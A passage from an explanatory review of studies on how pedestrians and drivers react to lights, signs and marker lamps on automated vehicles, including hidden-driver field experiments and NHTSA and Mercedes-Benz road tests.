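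### When the light contradicts the movement

In *Toward a Holistic Communication Approach to an Automated Vehicle's Communication With Pedestrians*, Lau, Jipp and Oehl (2022) studied how people weigh a light against a vehicle's movement. In an online experiment, 149 people watched 12 short videos of a small automated car or an automated bus approaching at 30 km/h. The vehicle either slowed or kept its speed. Its light band was off, steady to show that the vehicle was automated, or pulsing to show that it would yield, which was false when the vehicle kept its speed.

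Participants rated their willingness to cross from 1 (very low) to 7 (very high):

| Vehicle | No light | Steady light | Pulsing light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small car, slowing | 3.96 | 4.17 | 5.75 |
| Small car, not slowing | 1.89 | 2.22 | 3.55 |
| Bus, slowing | 3.78 | 4.17 | 5.67 |
| Bus, not slowing | 1.66 | 1.89 | 3.54 |

Compared with no light, the pulsing light raised willingness to cross by 1.7 to 1.9 points, whether or not the vehicle was slowing. Slowing raised it by about 2.1 points on average. People seem to have added the two cues together rather than ignoring a light that didn't match the vehicle's movement. They were still less willing to cross when a vehicle showed the light without slowing than when it slowed without the light.

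The false light also made the vehicles seem safer. Safety ratings for vehicles that kept their speed rose from 2.37 without a light to 3.58 for the car and 3.73 for the bus. (One sentence in the paper describes the car's rating as lower with the pulsing light, but the averages beside it show that it was higher.)

The steady light, which works like a marker lamp, also went with higher safety ratings than no light when the vehicles were not slowing (3.17 for the car and 2.97 for the bus). Lau and colleagues don't report a separate test of this difference, but across all the videos the steady light produced higher ratings than no light. Participants already knew that both vehicles were automated, so the light gave them no new information. A marker lamp might therefore reassure people about a vehicle that isn't going to stop.

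However, trusting the false light was not clearly a mistake. The videos ended with the vehicle 11 meters away and moving at 30 km/h. It could still have stopped in time, even with gentler braking than in the yielding videos. Participants never saw it drive past, so they did not learn that the light was false.

Video may also make a light seem more important than it would be on a street. The researchers excluded from further analysis 29 people who had not noticed the changes in the vehicle's movement or were unsure about them. A pulsing light is much easier to see on a computer screen. Lau and colleagues contrast their findings with an experiment by Dey and colleagues (2020), in which people relied mainly on the car's movement when the light contradicted it.

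### Repeated failures and older pedestrians

Hensch, Kreißig and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians’ Trust*, studied a signal that often failed. They showed videos of a car in a parking lot to 19 people aged 23 to 38 and 17 aged 65 to 77. Participants imagined walking across an empty parking space as the car approached at 15 km/h. A steady cyan light in the windshield meant that the car was driving itself, and a sweeping light meant that it would let them cross.

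In the first 18 trials, the light always matched the car's movement. In the next 18, it was wrong six times. In three of these failures, the sweeping light came on but the car drove straight past. In the other three, the car began to turn into the parking space, where it would have had to give way, but showed only the steady light. The researchers had not warned anyone that the signal might fail.

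Average trust on a seven-point scale rose from 4.75 before the trials to 5.32 after the correct ones, then fell to 4.04 after the failures, below its starting point. Participants' feeling of safety also fell, from 5.69 after the correct trials to 4.22 after the failures.

A trust score of 4.04 is about the middle of the scale, which seems high for a signal that was wrong in a third of the trials. But the false sweeping light did no harm, because the car drove straight past and never crossed the participant's path. The car's ordinary turn signal came on with the sweeping light, so it was also wrong in these trials and may account for some of the lost trust.

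The older group trusted the signal more throughout, averaging 5.17 compared with 4.29 for the younger group. Their opinion of its usefulness also fell less after the failures. This could be a problem, since older pedestrians are more likely to be badly hurt in a crash. But participants were rating a signal on a screen, and someone who rates it highly may still be careful at a real curb.

The experiment ended after the failures, so it didn't test whether trust would recover. Kaleefathullah and colleagues describe earlier research in which trust and perceived safety dropped sharply when a display showed the wrong symbol, but recovered as soon as the display worked again. Recovery may take longer after six failures than after one. It also isn't always desirable, because people are safer if they remain suspicious of a signal that is still unreliable.

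### What an unlit car means when only some cars have lights

A signal can also fail by staying off when a car yields. In the Leeds experiment, this happened in a quarter of the yielding encounters. Participants then felt more at risk, trusted the car less and stepped out later than when the light was on.

Participants' caution around unlit cars made sense, because only a third of those cars yielded in the normal encounters, compared with two-thirds of all cars. However, every participant met both lit and unlit cars, so the experiment can't show whether people waited longer for an unlit car than they would have if no car had a light.

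In real traffic, an unlit car may have no such light at all. What its darkness means then depends on how many cars are fitted with one. In the earlier example, 60% of cars yield, and the light comes on in 90% of approaches where a fitted car yields and 2% of those where it doesn't. If people can't tell which cars are fitted, these are the chances that an unlit car will yield:

| Share of cars fitted with a light | Chance that an unlit car will yield |
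|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| 10% | 58% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 90% | 22% |
| All | 13% |

These percentages are correct averages for unlit cars, but they can be badly wrong for a particular car. A car without the device yields 60% of the time, however many others have it. When 90% of cars have the device, a pedestrian who can't tell which unlit cars lack it will expect this car to yield only 22% of the time. Its driver may stop and wait for someone who doesn't intend to step out. The spread of lights on automated cars could therefore make it harder for human drivers to give way.

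Pedestrians could avoid this mistake if they could see which cars had an intent light. A marker lamp would help if every car with one also had an intent light, but under the Chinese and American drafts a car could have one without the other.

A more dangerous mistake would be to assume that one car's signal also applies to another car. *Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) tested linked signals meant to show that several automated vehicles were aware of each other. Some participants trusted the cars more because of the signals, while others thought the signals gave a false sense of safety. One participant took a Wi-Fi symbol to mean that the cars were communicating, but said that "seeing a car move ahead without yielding made me question its reliability." Another thought that if one car stopped for a pedestrian, the other should stop too.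 On a street where only some cars are linked, a pedestrian who expects this could walk out from in front of a stopped car into the path of an unlinked one.

### Practice and instruction

In the Leeds experiment, people stepped out slightly sooner and felt slightly less at risk as they gained experience with the working light. If this continued for months, people in a city where many cars had these lights might come to rely on them more than any participant has. The studies that bring people back for several sessions don't last nearly that long.

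In *Pedestrians' Crossing Decisions While Interacting With Automated Vehicles* (Joisten, Theobald and Abendroth, 2022), 21 people aged 21 to 26 attended three sessions within five days. Participants stood in front of a real car that approached at 20 km/h, and held down a button for as long as they felt safe to cross. In each session, they encountered the car four times with its driver visible and no signal, then 20 times with the driver hidden so that it appeared automated.

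The car appeared automated but had a hidden driver. For one group, a light band on the roof showed only that the car was automated. For the other, it also showed when the car had detected the participant and when it was yielding. The researchers analyzed the results of 17 people, after excluding three who had learned about the driver and one who did not finish.

These are the average shares of the approach during which people felt safe to cross:

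| Car | First session | Second session | Third session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apparently automated, yielding | 80% | 83% | 86% |
| Visible driver, yielding | 70% | 80% | 84% |
| Apparently automated, not yielding | 49% | 47% | 49% |
| Visible driver, not yielding | 46% | 47% | 48% |

Only the increase for the yielding car with a visible driver was statistically significant. That car had no signal, so participants were probably getting used to the test site and the way the car braked. It also came first in every session, when participants had the least practice. When the car was not going to stop, experience made no detectable difference.

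Signals that showed yielding may have helped most at close range. By the third session, participants who saw them felt safe in every recorded trial once the yielding car was within 10 meters, while some in the status-only group still hesitated. Over the whole approach, however, the groups did not differ significantly. The signals never failed, so the experiment could not show whether participants had come to trust them too much.

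Joisten and colleagues also describe a three-session video experiment by Faas and colleagues (2020), in which participants decided faster and felt safer and more confident over time. Hensch and colleagues cite what appears to be the same study as evidence that trust grew steadily over three weeks. The benefits of a working signal therefore seem to last, and may grow, for at least a few weeks. It is unknown whether people keep checking the car's movement after a year of correct lights.

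A few minutes of instruction can teach people what they would otherwise have to work out on the street. In Liu and Hirayama's parking lot experiment, participants read an explanation of the *ugokimasen* display and watched a demonstration. They learned that the message appeared after the car had detected a pedestrian and stopped, and that two blinks meant the car was about to leave.

After the instruction, participants found the car easier to understand and predict, and felt less danger and more relief. Their trust and hesitation did not change significantly. They walked about 5% more slowly, and their speed varied less for most of the crossing. Liu and Hirayama suggest that people felt no need to hurry because no driver was waiting for them. Walking more slowly kept them in front of the car for longer, which would put them at greater risk if it started moving too soon.

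Kaleefathullah and colleagues recommend teaching pedestrians that a car may light up for someone else. They had told their own participants only that a lit band meant the car was yielding, not how the display might fail, which probably encouraged participants to rely on it. An experiment could warn half of its participants about false lights and compare how many in each half step out the first time the display fails. If the warning made people ignore the light altogether, it would also remove the light's benefit.

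### How reliable a signal has to be

Trusting a signal is reasonable if the signal is reliable enough. Many people cross on a green walking signal with barely a glance at the traffic, and they usually cross safely. It might be reasonable to trust a car's intent light as much if it were wrong rarely enough.

How rarely the light must be false depends on what a pedestrian gains by believing it when it is true and loses by believing it when it is false. For a pedestrian who steps out as soon as the light comes on and never checks the car, the two sets of payoffs used earlier give limits of one false light in 20 and one in 500. Both limits are far too lenient for a real road.

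For a more realistic estimate, suppose trusting the light saves a pedestrian two seconds, and one in 20 false lights kills a pedestrian who doesn't check. Suppose also that the pedestrian has 40 years left to live and minds losing a second of life as much as waiting a second. Forty years is about 1.26 billion seconds, so each false light takes an average of 63 million seconds of life. Trusting the light without checking is therefore worthwhile only if the light is false less than about once in 30 million times. These assumptions are rough, but even if the answer is 100 times too strict, the light would have to be false less than about once in 300,000 times.

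Looking at the car changes the limit greatly, to about one in 300,000 if a glance takes no time and reveals 99 in 100 false lights. By either standard, the 19 people on the road at Leeds relied on the light too much.

Pedestrians can't learn from their own experience whether a light is that reliable. After 18 correct lights in a row, the true failure rate could still be as high as 15%. To be 95% sure it was below one in 500, a pedestrian would need about 1,500 encounters without a failure, which would take about a year at four a day. For one in 300,000, they would need about 900,000 encounters, or more than 600 years. Pedestrians would therefore have to depend on companies or regulators to measure and publish the rate. A company with a large fleet could collect enough data. The rate would have to count lights meant for someone else as failures, as well as broken lamps.

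## Staged encounters between pedestrians and real vehicles

Simulator studies don't show how people would react to a real car that could hurt them. Researchers can test this without an automated vehicle by staging encounters in which a hidden or disguised driver operates an ordinary car, so that pedestrians think it is driving itself.

### Making a driven car look driverless

In *Ghost Driver*, Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016) at Stanford University dressed the driver as a car seat. They built the costume from wire mesh and papier-mâché and put an ordinary seat cover over it, with a panel of sheer black fabric for the driver to see through. The driver wore black gloves and held the wheel at the bottom to steer.

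Other teams used a decoy driver. *Interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles* (Rodríguez Palmeiro, Van der Kint and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier study that used a right-hand-drive car with a dummy steering wheel on the left. Pedestrians took the person on the left for the driver, and that person could read a newspaper or use a phone.

These methods expose pedestrians to a car with real weight, speed and braking, but they can't show how people respond to the way an automated system drives, because a person still decides when to brake and where to stop. Rothenbücher and colleagues knew how automated cars drove only from anecdotes, such as reports that they were slow. But when they ran their study in 2015, California required a person in the driver's seat of every automated test car, so hiding the driver was the practical way to show pedestrians a car that appeared to have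 no one in it.

### A "self-driving" sign on a closed road

Rodríguez Palmeiro and colleagues, from Delft University of Technology and the Dutch road safety institute SWOV, tested a status signal, a sign reading "self-driving." They recruited 24 people aged 19 to 30 at the university. Participants knew the study was about pedestrians and vehicles, but not that any of the cars would seem automated.

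The researchers closed a road at the edge of the campus and used a white Toyota Prius. In most encounters, the front passenger drove it with a joystick while a decoy sat behind the wheel. The car reached 25 km/h, slowed to between 10 and 15 km/h by the time it was 20 meters away, and then either stopped or drove past.

Ethics rules did not allow participants to cross. They stood with their backs to the road, turned around when told to, walked to the curb, and took a step back at the last moment when they would still have crossed. The researchers measured how far away the car was at that moment. Each participant encountered five versions of the car four times each. These are the averages for both directions of approach:

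| Version of the car | Distance when people stepped back | Time gap | Stress (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driven normally, no sign | 20.2 m | 5.6 s | 2.8 |
| Joystick, attentive decoy, no sign | 19.4 m | 7.4 s | 2.4 |
| Joystick, decoy with a newspaper, no sign | 19.1 m | 7.3 s | 2.8 |
| Joystick, inattentive decoy, signs on hood and door | 19.6 m | 7.6 s | 2.8 |
| Joystick, inattentive decoy, sign on roof | 19.6 m | 7.1 s | 2.5 |

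The time gap was shorter for the normally driven car because it approached faster than the joystick versions, so only the four joystick versions can be compared fairly. They did not differ significantly in distance, time gap or stress.

Twenty of the 24 participants said they had noticed the signs before deciding, and 14 of those said the signs had influenced them. Seven of these 14 felt less safe, more doubtful or more careful, while three expected the car to stop and felt safe. The paper's discussion says that a majority felt less safe, but seven is only half of those who reported an influence.

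The signs therefore had no detectable effect on the decision or on the stress people reported at the time, but they did affect how people described their decisions afterwards. When the researchers asked people after each encounter what had made them step back, speed and distance made up 60% of all the reasons given. The signs made up only 12% of the reasons for the labelled cars.

The averages could hide opposite reactions, with the sign making some people bolder and others more cautious. The design also didn't isolate the sign's effect, because both labelled versions had an inattentive decoy. If the sign had reassured people about as much as the decoy worried them, the two effects would have canceled out. That is less likely, because people stepped back at about the same distance when the decoy was reading a newspaper and there was no sign.

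A bigger problem is that many participants did not believe the car was automated, so they had little reason to act on a "self-driving" sign. Of the 20 participants whose answers the researchers could use, nine thought a person had driven the car every time, and nine thought it had driven itself at least some of the time.

People may react more strongly when they only have to say what they would do. In the study with the dummy steering wheel, most of the 13 participants said they would be unwilling to cross if the driver was inattentive or missing, but all were willing when the driver made eye contact. *Evaluating Interactions with Non-existing Automated Vehicles* (Habibovic, Andersson and colleagues, 2016) similarly describes a field experiment in which the manual car's driver actively sought eye contact. This comparison favors the manual car, since some studies of ordinary traffic have found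 that pedestrians and drivers rarely make eye contact.

### Light signals on a real car

In *Go Ahead, Please!*, Loew, Graefe and colleagues (2022) tested intent signals on a road with other traffic on the grounds of the Technical University of Munich. They told 30 people aged 19 to 30 that the experiment was about tracking their movements by GPS. Participants walked a set route, stopping at marks on the ground until an experimenter told them to go on. They repeatedly met a BMW i3 whose driver was hidden under a seat cover.

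The car approached at 20 km/h and always stopped. In a quarter of the encounters it had no signal. In the others, one of three cyan signals came on as the car began to brake:

| Signal | Intended meaning | Average time before people stepped out |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 2.3 s |
| Whole light band pulsing slowly | "I'm letting you go ahead" | 1.4 s |
| Pulsing band and a lamp aimed at the pedestrian | "I saw you" and "I'm letting you go ahead" | 1.5 s |
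| Short section of the band following the pedestrian | "I saw you" | 1.7 s |

The two signals with a pulsing band made people step out significantly sooner than no signal did. The difference between the short section and no signal could be due to chance. A car that has seen you may still not stop, so participants may have needed longer to work out what it would do.

It is unclear whether the light led people to step out in front of a moving car. Loew and colleagues report that the car began to brake 7 meters from the participant and stopped 4 meters away. Stopping within those 3 meters from 20 km/h would take about 1.1 seconds, so on average people would have set off after the car had stopped, even with the fastest signal. But they also report using the electric car's regenerative braking, which is normally too gentle to stop a car in 3 meters. If the braking distance was longer than reported,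 many people set off while the car was still rolling.

Because the car stopped every time, participants could learn that it was safe to cross whatever the light did. The researchers varied the order of the signals, so this learning is unlikely to explain why people were faster with the pulsing band. However, the experiment can't show whether anyone relied on the band too much. The researchers also couldn't use half the crossing data, because the interactions at one of the two crossing points did not go smoothly enough to analyze.

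In interviews afterwards, 27 of the 29 people in the analysis recalled each of the light-band designs, but only 13 recalled the lamp, and three had mistaken it for a camera. Of the 21 who had felt well informed about what the car would do next, 16 mentioned its braking and 11 mentioned the signals. Participants gave high confidence ratings for all three signals, but nobody rated the car without a signal, so these ratings don't show that the signals made people feel safer.

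Loew and colleagues also summarize earlier tests of the same family of signals. In a Leeds simulator, people crossed sooner when a signal was on. In a BMW simulator, the pulsing band sped up crossing only when participants had learned what it meant. On a test track in Turin, the signals may not have affected crossing decisions, though the short section of light may have made people more confident. These results are consistent with an earlier review, which found that virtual reality studies tend to clearly favor signals, while tests with physical prototypes and disguised cars are more mixed. Tran, Dey and Tomitsch (2026) cite that review in *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles*, their analysis of 620 publications.

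### Passers-by who did not know

Participants who know they are in an experiment may pay more attention to a car than they would on their way to work. The Stanford team avoided this by filming passersby who had not signed up for a study. They fitted a Volkswagen e-Golf with a lidar sensor, radars, cameras and stickers reading "Stanford Autonomous Car." When someone walked toward the crosswalk at a parking lot exit, a coordinator radioed the hidden driver, who tried to arrive just as the pedestrian was about to cross.

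The team filmed 49 people there and 18 at a traffic circle, where they mainly studied cyclists. Of the 30 people they interviewed, 24 had noticed there was no driver, and 26 thought the car was driving itself. Yet only two of the 67 people filmed clearly went around the car to avoid passing in front of it.

Both did so on the second day, when the driver approached faster, stopped later and briefly moved off again as people were about to cross. Others that day slowed down, stopped or looked for a driver. The empty seat alone seems to have bothered people less than a car that stopped and then started again. One person said they would "have a really negative reaction towards" a human who drove like that, but was more forgiving of the automated car.

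Rothenbücher and colleagues suggest that designers may not need special lights to replace a driver's gaze. Their evidence is limited because they had no ordinary car for comparison and judged from the videos whether people crossed normally. The car also had stickers signalling its status in every encounter, so the study can't show how people would have reacted without them.

*On face value* (Large, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger study at the University of Nottingham, which included a car without a signal. A driver disguised as a car seat drove a Nissan Leaf around the campus, stopping for everyone who wanted to cross. A second researcher sat in the back like a robotaxi passenger and operated the signals. One signal was a face that looked toward the pedestrian, smiled and displayed "I'm giving way." Another showed a picture of a car with the words "giving way," and a third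 used only a moving light above the windshield.

The team analyzed video of 520 pedestrians. Only four crossed behind the car, three when it showed the face and one when it had no signal. More than 80% kept a steady pace in every condition. People took longest to cross in front of the car when it showed the face, averaging 8.5 seconds, compared with 7.6 seconds when it had no signal. Glances at the car averaged 2.9 seconds with the face and 1.9 seconds without a signal. Some people stopped in the road to take a photograph. Large and colleagues attribute the slower crossing to curiosity, which might fade with familiarity.

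Sixty-four people also completed a survey. Of the 43 who had been waiting to cross, 17 had noticed the signal before deciding, and only 10 said it had influenced their decision. Three of the four crossing points were zebra crossings, where pedestrians expect cars to stop, so the signals could add little there. This matches the simulator experiment in Leeds, where a light made no detectable difference at a zebra crossing.

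Some hidden-driver studies have found larger reactions. In *On-Road and Online Studies to Investigate Beliefs and Behaviors* (2020), researchers studied 130 people in the Netherlands and concluded that pedestrians changed their behavior when they encountered a hidden-driver car. Large and colleagues also describe earlier studies in which some people were aggressive toward the car or played with it to test its sensors.

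### Observed and unaware pedestrians compared

The main staged encounters differed in what pedestrians knew and in what they had to do:

| Study | What pedestrians knew | What they did | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rodríguez Palmeiro and colleagues | They were in an experiment about pedestrians and vehicles | Stepped back when they would no longer cross | No detectable effect of the signs |
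| Loew and colleagues | They were in an experiment, supposedly about GPS | Crossed on a set route | Stepped out up to 0.9 seconds sooner with a signal |
| Rothenbücher and colleagues | Nothing about the study | Went about their day | 2 of 67 clearly avoided the car |
| Large and colleagues | Nothing about the study | Went about their day | Almost all crossed in front of the car, with or without a signal |

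The studies differ most clearly in how many people noticed the signal. In Munich, 27 of 29 participants recalled the pulsing band, and in Delft, 20 of 24 had seen the signs. In Nottingham, only 40% of those waiting to cross had noticed the signal before deciding. Participants who face the same car 12 or 20 times in an hour have little else to look at. The same was true in the three-session field study, where participants stood facing the car and held down a button.

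The comparison isn't exact, because participants in Munich had many chances to notice the band and most people in Nottingham probably had only one or two. Still, a signal that works well in an experiment may have less effect on a busy street because fewer people look at it in time.

The Nottingham results are compatible with those from Munich. In Munich, the signals affected how long people waited at the curb before stepping out. Large and colleagues measured how long people took to cross but didn't report how long they waited, so they may have missed a one-second reduction in waiting time.

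### Shuttles and robotaxis

Passers-by in most staged encounters see the car once or twice, but people who live near an automated shuttle, a small bus that usually runs slowly on a fixed route, can get used to it. According to SWOV's *How do other road users react to self-driving vehicles?*, cyclists who had encountered a shuttle before felt more positive about it but were less inclined to give it the right of way.

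The game of chicken predicts this result once people learn that a vehicle will stop for them. The result also shows why a more favorable opinion of automated vehicles isn't necessarily good for safety or traffic, since a shuttle may have to brake more often for people who like it. However, cyclists who are less inclined to yield don't necessarily force the shuttle to brake. Some may have learned how much room it leaves.

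SWOV reports that pedestrians and cyclists seem more cautious about crossing in front of self-driving vehicles than in front of conventional ones, although the Delft experiment found no such difference.

Robotaxis offer the best chance to study signals on vehicles that really drive themselves. Waymo has used its roof display on American streets, while most publicly documented automated vehicles in China appear to have no dedicated external signals, according to Tran and colleagues. Nobody seems to have published an observational study of how pedestrians respond to the messages on Waymo's cars.

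The available reports are about how the cars move. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) describes how the journalist Geoffrey Fowler stepped onto a marked crosswalk in San Francisco and waited to see whether Waymo's cars would stop. In one week, he recorded more than a dozen that did not. This count leaves out the cars that did stop, so it doesn't give a failure rate, but it suggests that pedestrians would have been wrong to expect every robotaxi to yield.

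WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets* reports that William Riggs, an engineering professor, saw a Waymo car creep forward before a pedestrian had finished crossing. Waymo said it wanted its cars to be assertive so they would blend into traffic and be more predictable. But at Stanford, when a car stopped and then started moving again, it made people hesitate and look for a driver.

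Waymo could test its pedestrian symbol by leaving it off in a random half of the encounters in which a car yields, and using the car's cameras to measure how long pedestrians wait before stepping out. To find out whether people rely on the symbol too much, the company would also have to record how often pedestrians check for traffic in the next lane.

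## Drivers on public roads near a labelled or lit vehicle

Drivers near an automated car decide how closely to follow it, how long to stay beside it and how much room to leave when they pull in ahead. Following distance is a particular concern, because Waymo reported 78 serious crashes from the middle of August 2025 to the middle of March 2026, and in 48 of them another vehicle hit its car from behind, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*.

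Several teams have driven the same car with and without a label or lamp to see whether other drivers treat it differently. NHTSA published the largest of these experiments in June 2026, although the driving took place in 2019.

### A disguised Cadillac in Maryland

For *Conventional Vehicle Driver and Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Interactions*, Jenness, Benedick and colleagues (2026) made a 2018 Cadillac CT6 look automated by wrapping its sides and rear in signs reading "self-driving" and "automated vehicle" and putting an equipment pod on the roof. A lit panel on the back of the pod read either "Automation ON" or "Automation OFF." On other trips, the car had no signs or pod and looked like an ordinary Cadillac with tinted rear windows.

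The same researcher always drove, wearing sunglasses and avoiding eye contact. In the manual style, the driver kept both hands high on the wheel, kept pace with traffic up to 5 mph (8 km/h) over the limit, and let the speed vary a little. In the "automated" style, the driver kept both hands out of sight while Super Cruise steered the car and held it to the speed limit. Super Cruise is a Level 2 system, so the Cadillac was never an automated vehicle, even with the ON sign lit.

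The team made eight trips with each combination of three appearances and two driving styles, for a total of 48. They drove a loop of highways near Washington, D.C., in daylight and fair weather, outside rush hour. The Cadillac mostly kept to the right-hand lane. A second researcher sat in the back and recorded how other drivers reacted as they passed on the left. A camera timed the passes, and sensors measured the gaps to the vehicles ahead and behind.

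These are the results for both driving styles together:

| What other drivers did | Plain car | Car with signs |
|---|---|---|
| Looked at it for more than 2 seconds | 35 of 1,200 (2.9%) | 758 of 2,558 (29.6%) |
| Looked surprised | 1 of 1,200 (0.1%) | 137 of 2,558 (5.4%) |
| Waved or gestured | 0 of 1,200 | 20 of 2,558 (0.8%) |
| Moved a lane farther away while passing | 31 of 1,231 (2.5%) | 128 of 2,686 (4.8%) |
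| Tailgated | 75 of 675 (11.1%) | 177 of 1,448 (12.2%) |
| Cut in | 51 of 431 (11.8%) | 117 of 869 (13.5%) |

Tailgating meant following less than a second behind the Cadillac for at least 20 seconds, and cutting in meant entering its lane less than 0.6 seconds ahead of it. The differences in these two behaviors could be due to chance, but the differences in the other four are too large to be.

Drivers also took longer to pass the Cadillac when it had signs, averaging 5.5 to 6.0 seconds compared with about 4.5 without them. The camera covered a fixed stretch of road beside the car, so the longer times mean that drivers passed at a relative speed roughly a fifth lower, for example about 8 km/h faster than the car instead of 10 km/h.

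People in 28 passing vehicles, including some drivers, appeared to take photos or videos of the car, and only when it had signs. Opponents of labels had warned of this kind of distraction. Jenness and colleagues cite earlier research that links two-second glances away from the road, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 56 meters, to a higher risk of crashing. They did not measure whether the drivers who stared were slower to notice other hazards.

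Drivers may have moved left because they were wary of the Cadillac, or because they wanted to get past others who had slowed down to look at it. The experiment doesn't show which, because nobody asked the drivers what they were thinking or what they expected the car to do.

Drivers showed little sign of exploiting the labelled car. About 27 vehicles per trip moved into the lane ahead of it, the same as for the plain car, and a similar share of them cut in. However, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, because the true rate of cut-ins could be from about 2 percentage points lower to 5 points higher with the signs than without them.

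### Whether the words on the sign mattered

A car wrapped in strange signs attracts attention whatever the signs say. At the time, nobody was testing automated cars in the Washington area, so the Cadillac was a novelty. Jenness and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that drivers also responded to the sign's meaning. Their evidence is that reactions differed between the ON and OFF signs, even though the car looked almost the same with either:

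| What other drivers did | Plain car | OFF sign | ON sign | Chance of such a gap between OFF and ON if the wording made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looked for more than 2 seconds | 2.9% | 28.4% | 30.8% | 19% |
| Moved a lane farther away | 2.5% | 4.2% | 5.3% | 15% |
| Looked surprised | 0.1% | 3.9% | 6.7% | 0.2% |
| Tailgated | 11.1% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2% |

The tailgating result is weak. A test across all six combinations of appearance and driving style found no significant difference, and neither did a comparison of the car with and without signs. The difference appeared only when the researchers pooled the two driving styles and compared 105 tailgaters among 743 drivers behind the OFF sign with 72 among 705 behind the ON sign. (One table in NHTSA's report implies 735 drivers behind the ON sign, but the other tables and the test itself fit 705.)

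The researchers compared the ON and OFF signs on eight measures. Even if the wording had no effect, there would be about a one-in-three chance that at least one comparison would be significant at the usual 5% level. After a correction for eight comparisons, the difference in tailgating is no longer significant. The statistical test also treats every driver as independent, although the drivers behind each sign came from only 16 trips. A few trips in heavier traffic could have produced much of the difference.

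Even if the difference is real, it doesn't show that an automated car gets more room than an ordinary one. Drivers tailgated the car with the ON sign about as often as the plain car, and the car with the OFF sign more often than either. Perhaps drivers were curious and came close to any car with signs, then dropped back if they read that the automation was on. This explanation would support the researchers' claim, but they have no data to test it.

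The difference in surprise is much less likely to be due to chance and would still be significant after the correction. Surprise was also most common, at 8.1%, when the ON sign was lit and the driver's hands were hidden, as one would expect if people had read the sign and then looked for a driver. But the observer who judged the faces knew which sign was lit and had only seconds to decide whether a stranger in another car looked surprised. The team had planned for people who didn't know the condition to judge the faces from video, but the video was not clear enough. Sensors recorded the tailgating, so the observer's expectations could not have affected that result.

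Some drivers probably read the sign and found it surprising. The larger effects, on long glances and passing times, were about the same whether the sign showed ON or OFF. This suggests that they came from the car's unusual look or from the words "self-driving," which appeared in both cases. Jenness and colleagues note that testing a car with unusual signs unrelated to automation could help separate these explanations.

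The researchers couldn't remove the wrap between trips, so they completed half of the plain trips, then all the trips with signs, then the remaining plain ones. This order balances out a steady change in traffic over the months, but not a temporary change in the middle, such as roadworks. The comparison of ON with OFF avoids this problem because all those trips took place in the same period.

The age of the data matters more for findings on whether drivers exploit automated cars than for findings on whether they stare at them, because drivers who had never encountered one had no chance to learn that it would make room for them. People in Phoenix or San Francisco today may stare less and cut in more, and they mostly encounter the cars on city streets rather than highways.

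### Marker lamps in California and Germany

A marker lamp is far less conspicuous than the Cadillac's signs. According to the California Highway Patrol's *Mercedes-Benz Blue-Green Marker Lamps* (2024), the state allowed Mercedes-Benz to fit the lamps specifically to study how other road users interact with them. The company's engineers reported the results in a conference paper, *ADS Marker Lamps* (Betz, Bohn and colleagues, 2025).

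In California, five Mercedes-Benz EQS cars drove in Level 3 mode at up to 40 mph (64 km/h), for 181 hours with the lamps on and 141 hours with them off. Unlike the Cadillac, these cars were driving themselves, and they looked the same in both conditions apart from the lamps. The comparison therefore tests a status signal more directly than the one in Maryland.

The engineers first looked at how closely other drivers followed, using 109 hours with the lamps on and 87 with them off. They report an average distance of 49.5 feet with the lamps on and 48.4 feet with them off, but average time gaps of 1.65 and 1.69 seconds respectively, which would mean drivers followed slightly closer in time with the lamps on.

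The paper most likely swaps the two times. Swapping them back makes both pairs of figures imply the same speed, about 20 mph, and puts the longer gap with the lamps, as in the paper's chart. If so, the lamps led drivers to stay farther back, but only by 1.1 feet (34 cm), or 0.04 seconds, which would hardly help a driver who had to brake suddenly. The analysis also excluded gaps longer than 2.5 seconds, so it would have missed any drivers who stayed much farther back.

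The engineers then counted "aggressive driving events," times when the test car braked harshly or another car cut in. They excluded events they didn't think aggressive driving had caused. That left 36 events with the lamps off (0.26 an hour) and 52 with the lamps on (0.29 an hour).

Betz and colleagues detected no increase in aggressive driving with the lamps on, but they recorded too few events to support their conclusion that there was none. The true rate could be anywhere from about 25% lower to 70% higher with the lamps on than with them off. The company would need roughly 1,100 hours of driving with the lamps on, and as many with them off, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 25% increase.

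In Germany, two cars drove in tandem at up to 95 km/h, one with its lamps on and the other with them off, for about 165 hours each. The engineers measured how the gap to the car behind had changed two and four seconds after the automated system took over. They found no difference between the lit and unlit cars. At higher speeds the car behind came closer to both, because the Level 3 system begins by increasing its distance from the car in front. Four seconds is very little time for a driver to notice a lamp, work out what it means and drop back.

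The German test drivers also noted anything they thought was a reaction to the lamps. When the paper appeared, the engineers had analyzed about half of the driving with the lamps on. About half of the roughly 30 notes were about the distance to the car behind, usually recording that it had not increased. A quarter described people looking across from passing cars. Five times, an overtaking driver seemed to slow down to look, and one driver took photos and gestured. None of the test drivers reported a dangerous event.

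These notes include no comparison with the lamps off, and a person in the driver's seat would miss some glances that a dedicated observer would record. Still, reactions were much rarer than in Maryland, where almost three in ten passing drivers stared, so the Maryland results may overstate how much a small turquoise lamp would distract people.

The company also surveyed 873 Californians, 894 other Americans and 39 police officers between December 2024 and March 2025. Among the general public, 63% liked the idea of making automated driving recognizable and 23% were neutral. Fewer than 16% expressed concerns about the lamps themselves. Participants rated the idea more positively when asked again at the end of the survey, perhaps because they had learned from the survey's questions what the lamps were for or what the company hoped to hear.

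Betz and colleagues also describe a survey of drivers in Japan, Britain, Germany and the United States, which Japanese experts presented to a United Nations working group in April 2025. One of the most common reasons drivers gave for wanting marker lamps was to anticipate what an automated car would do. Drivers in the two Mercedes-Benz road tests were not asked whether the lamps had helped them do this.

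### Drivers who knew which car was which

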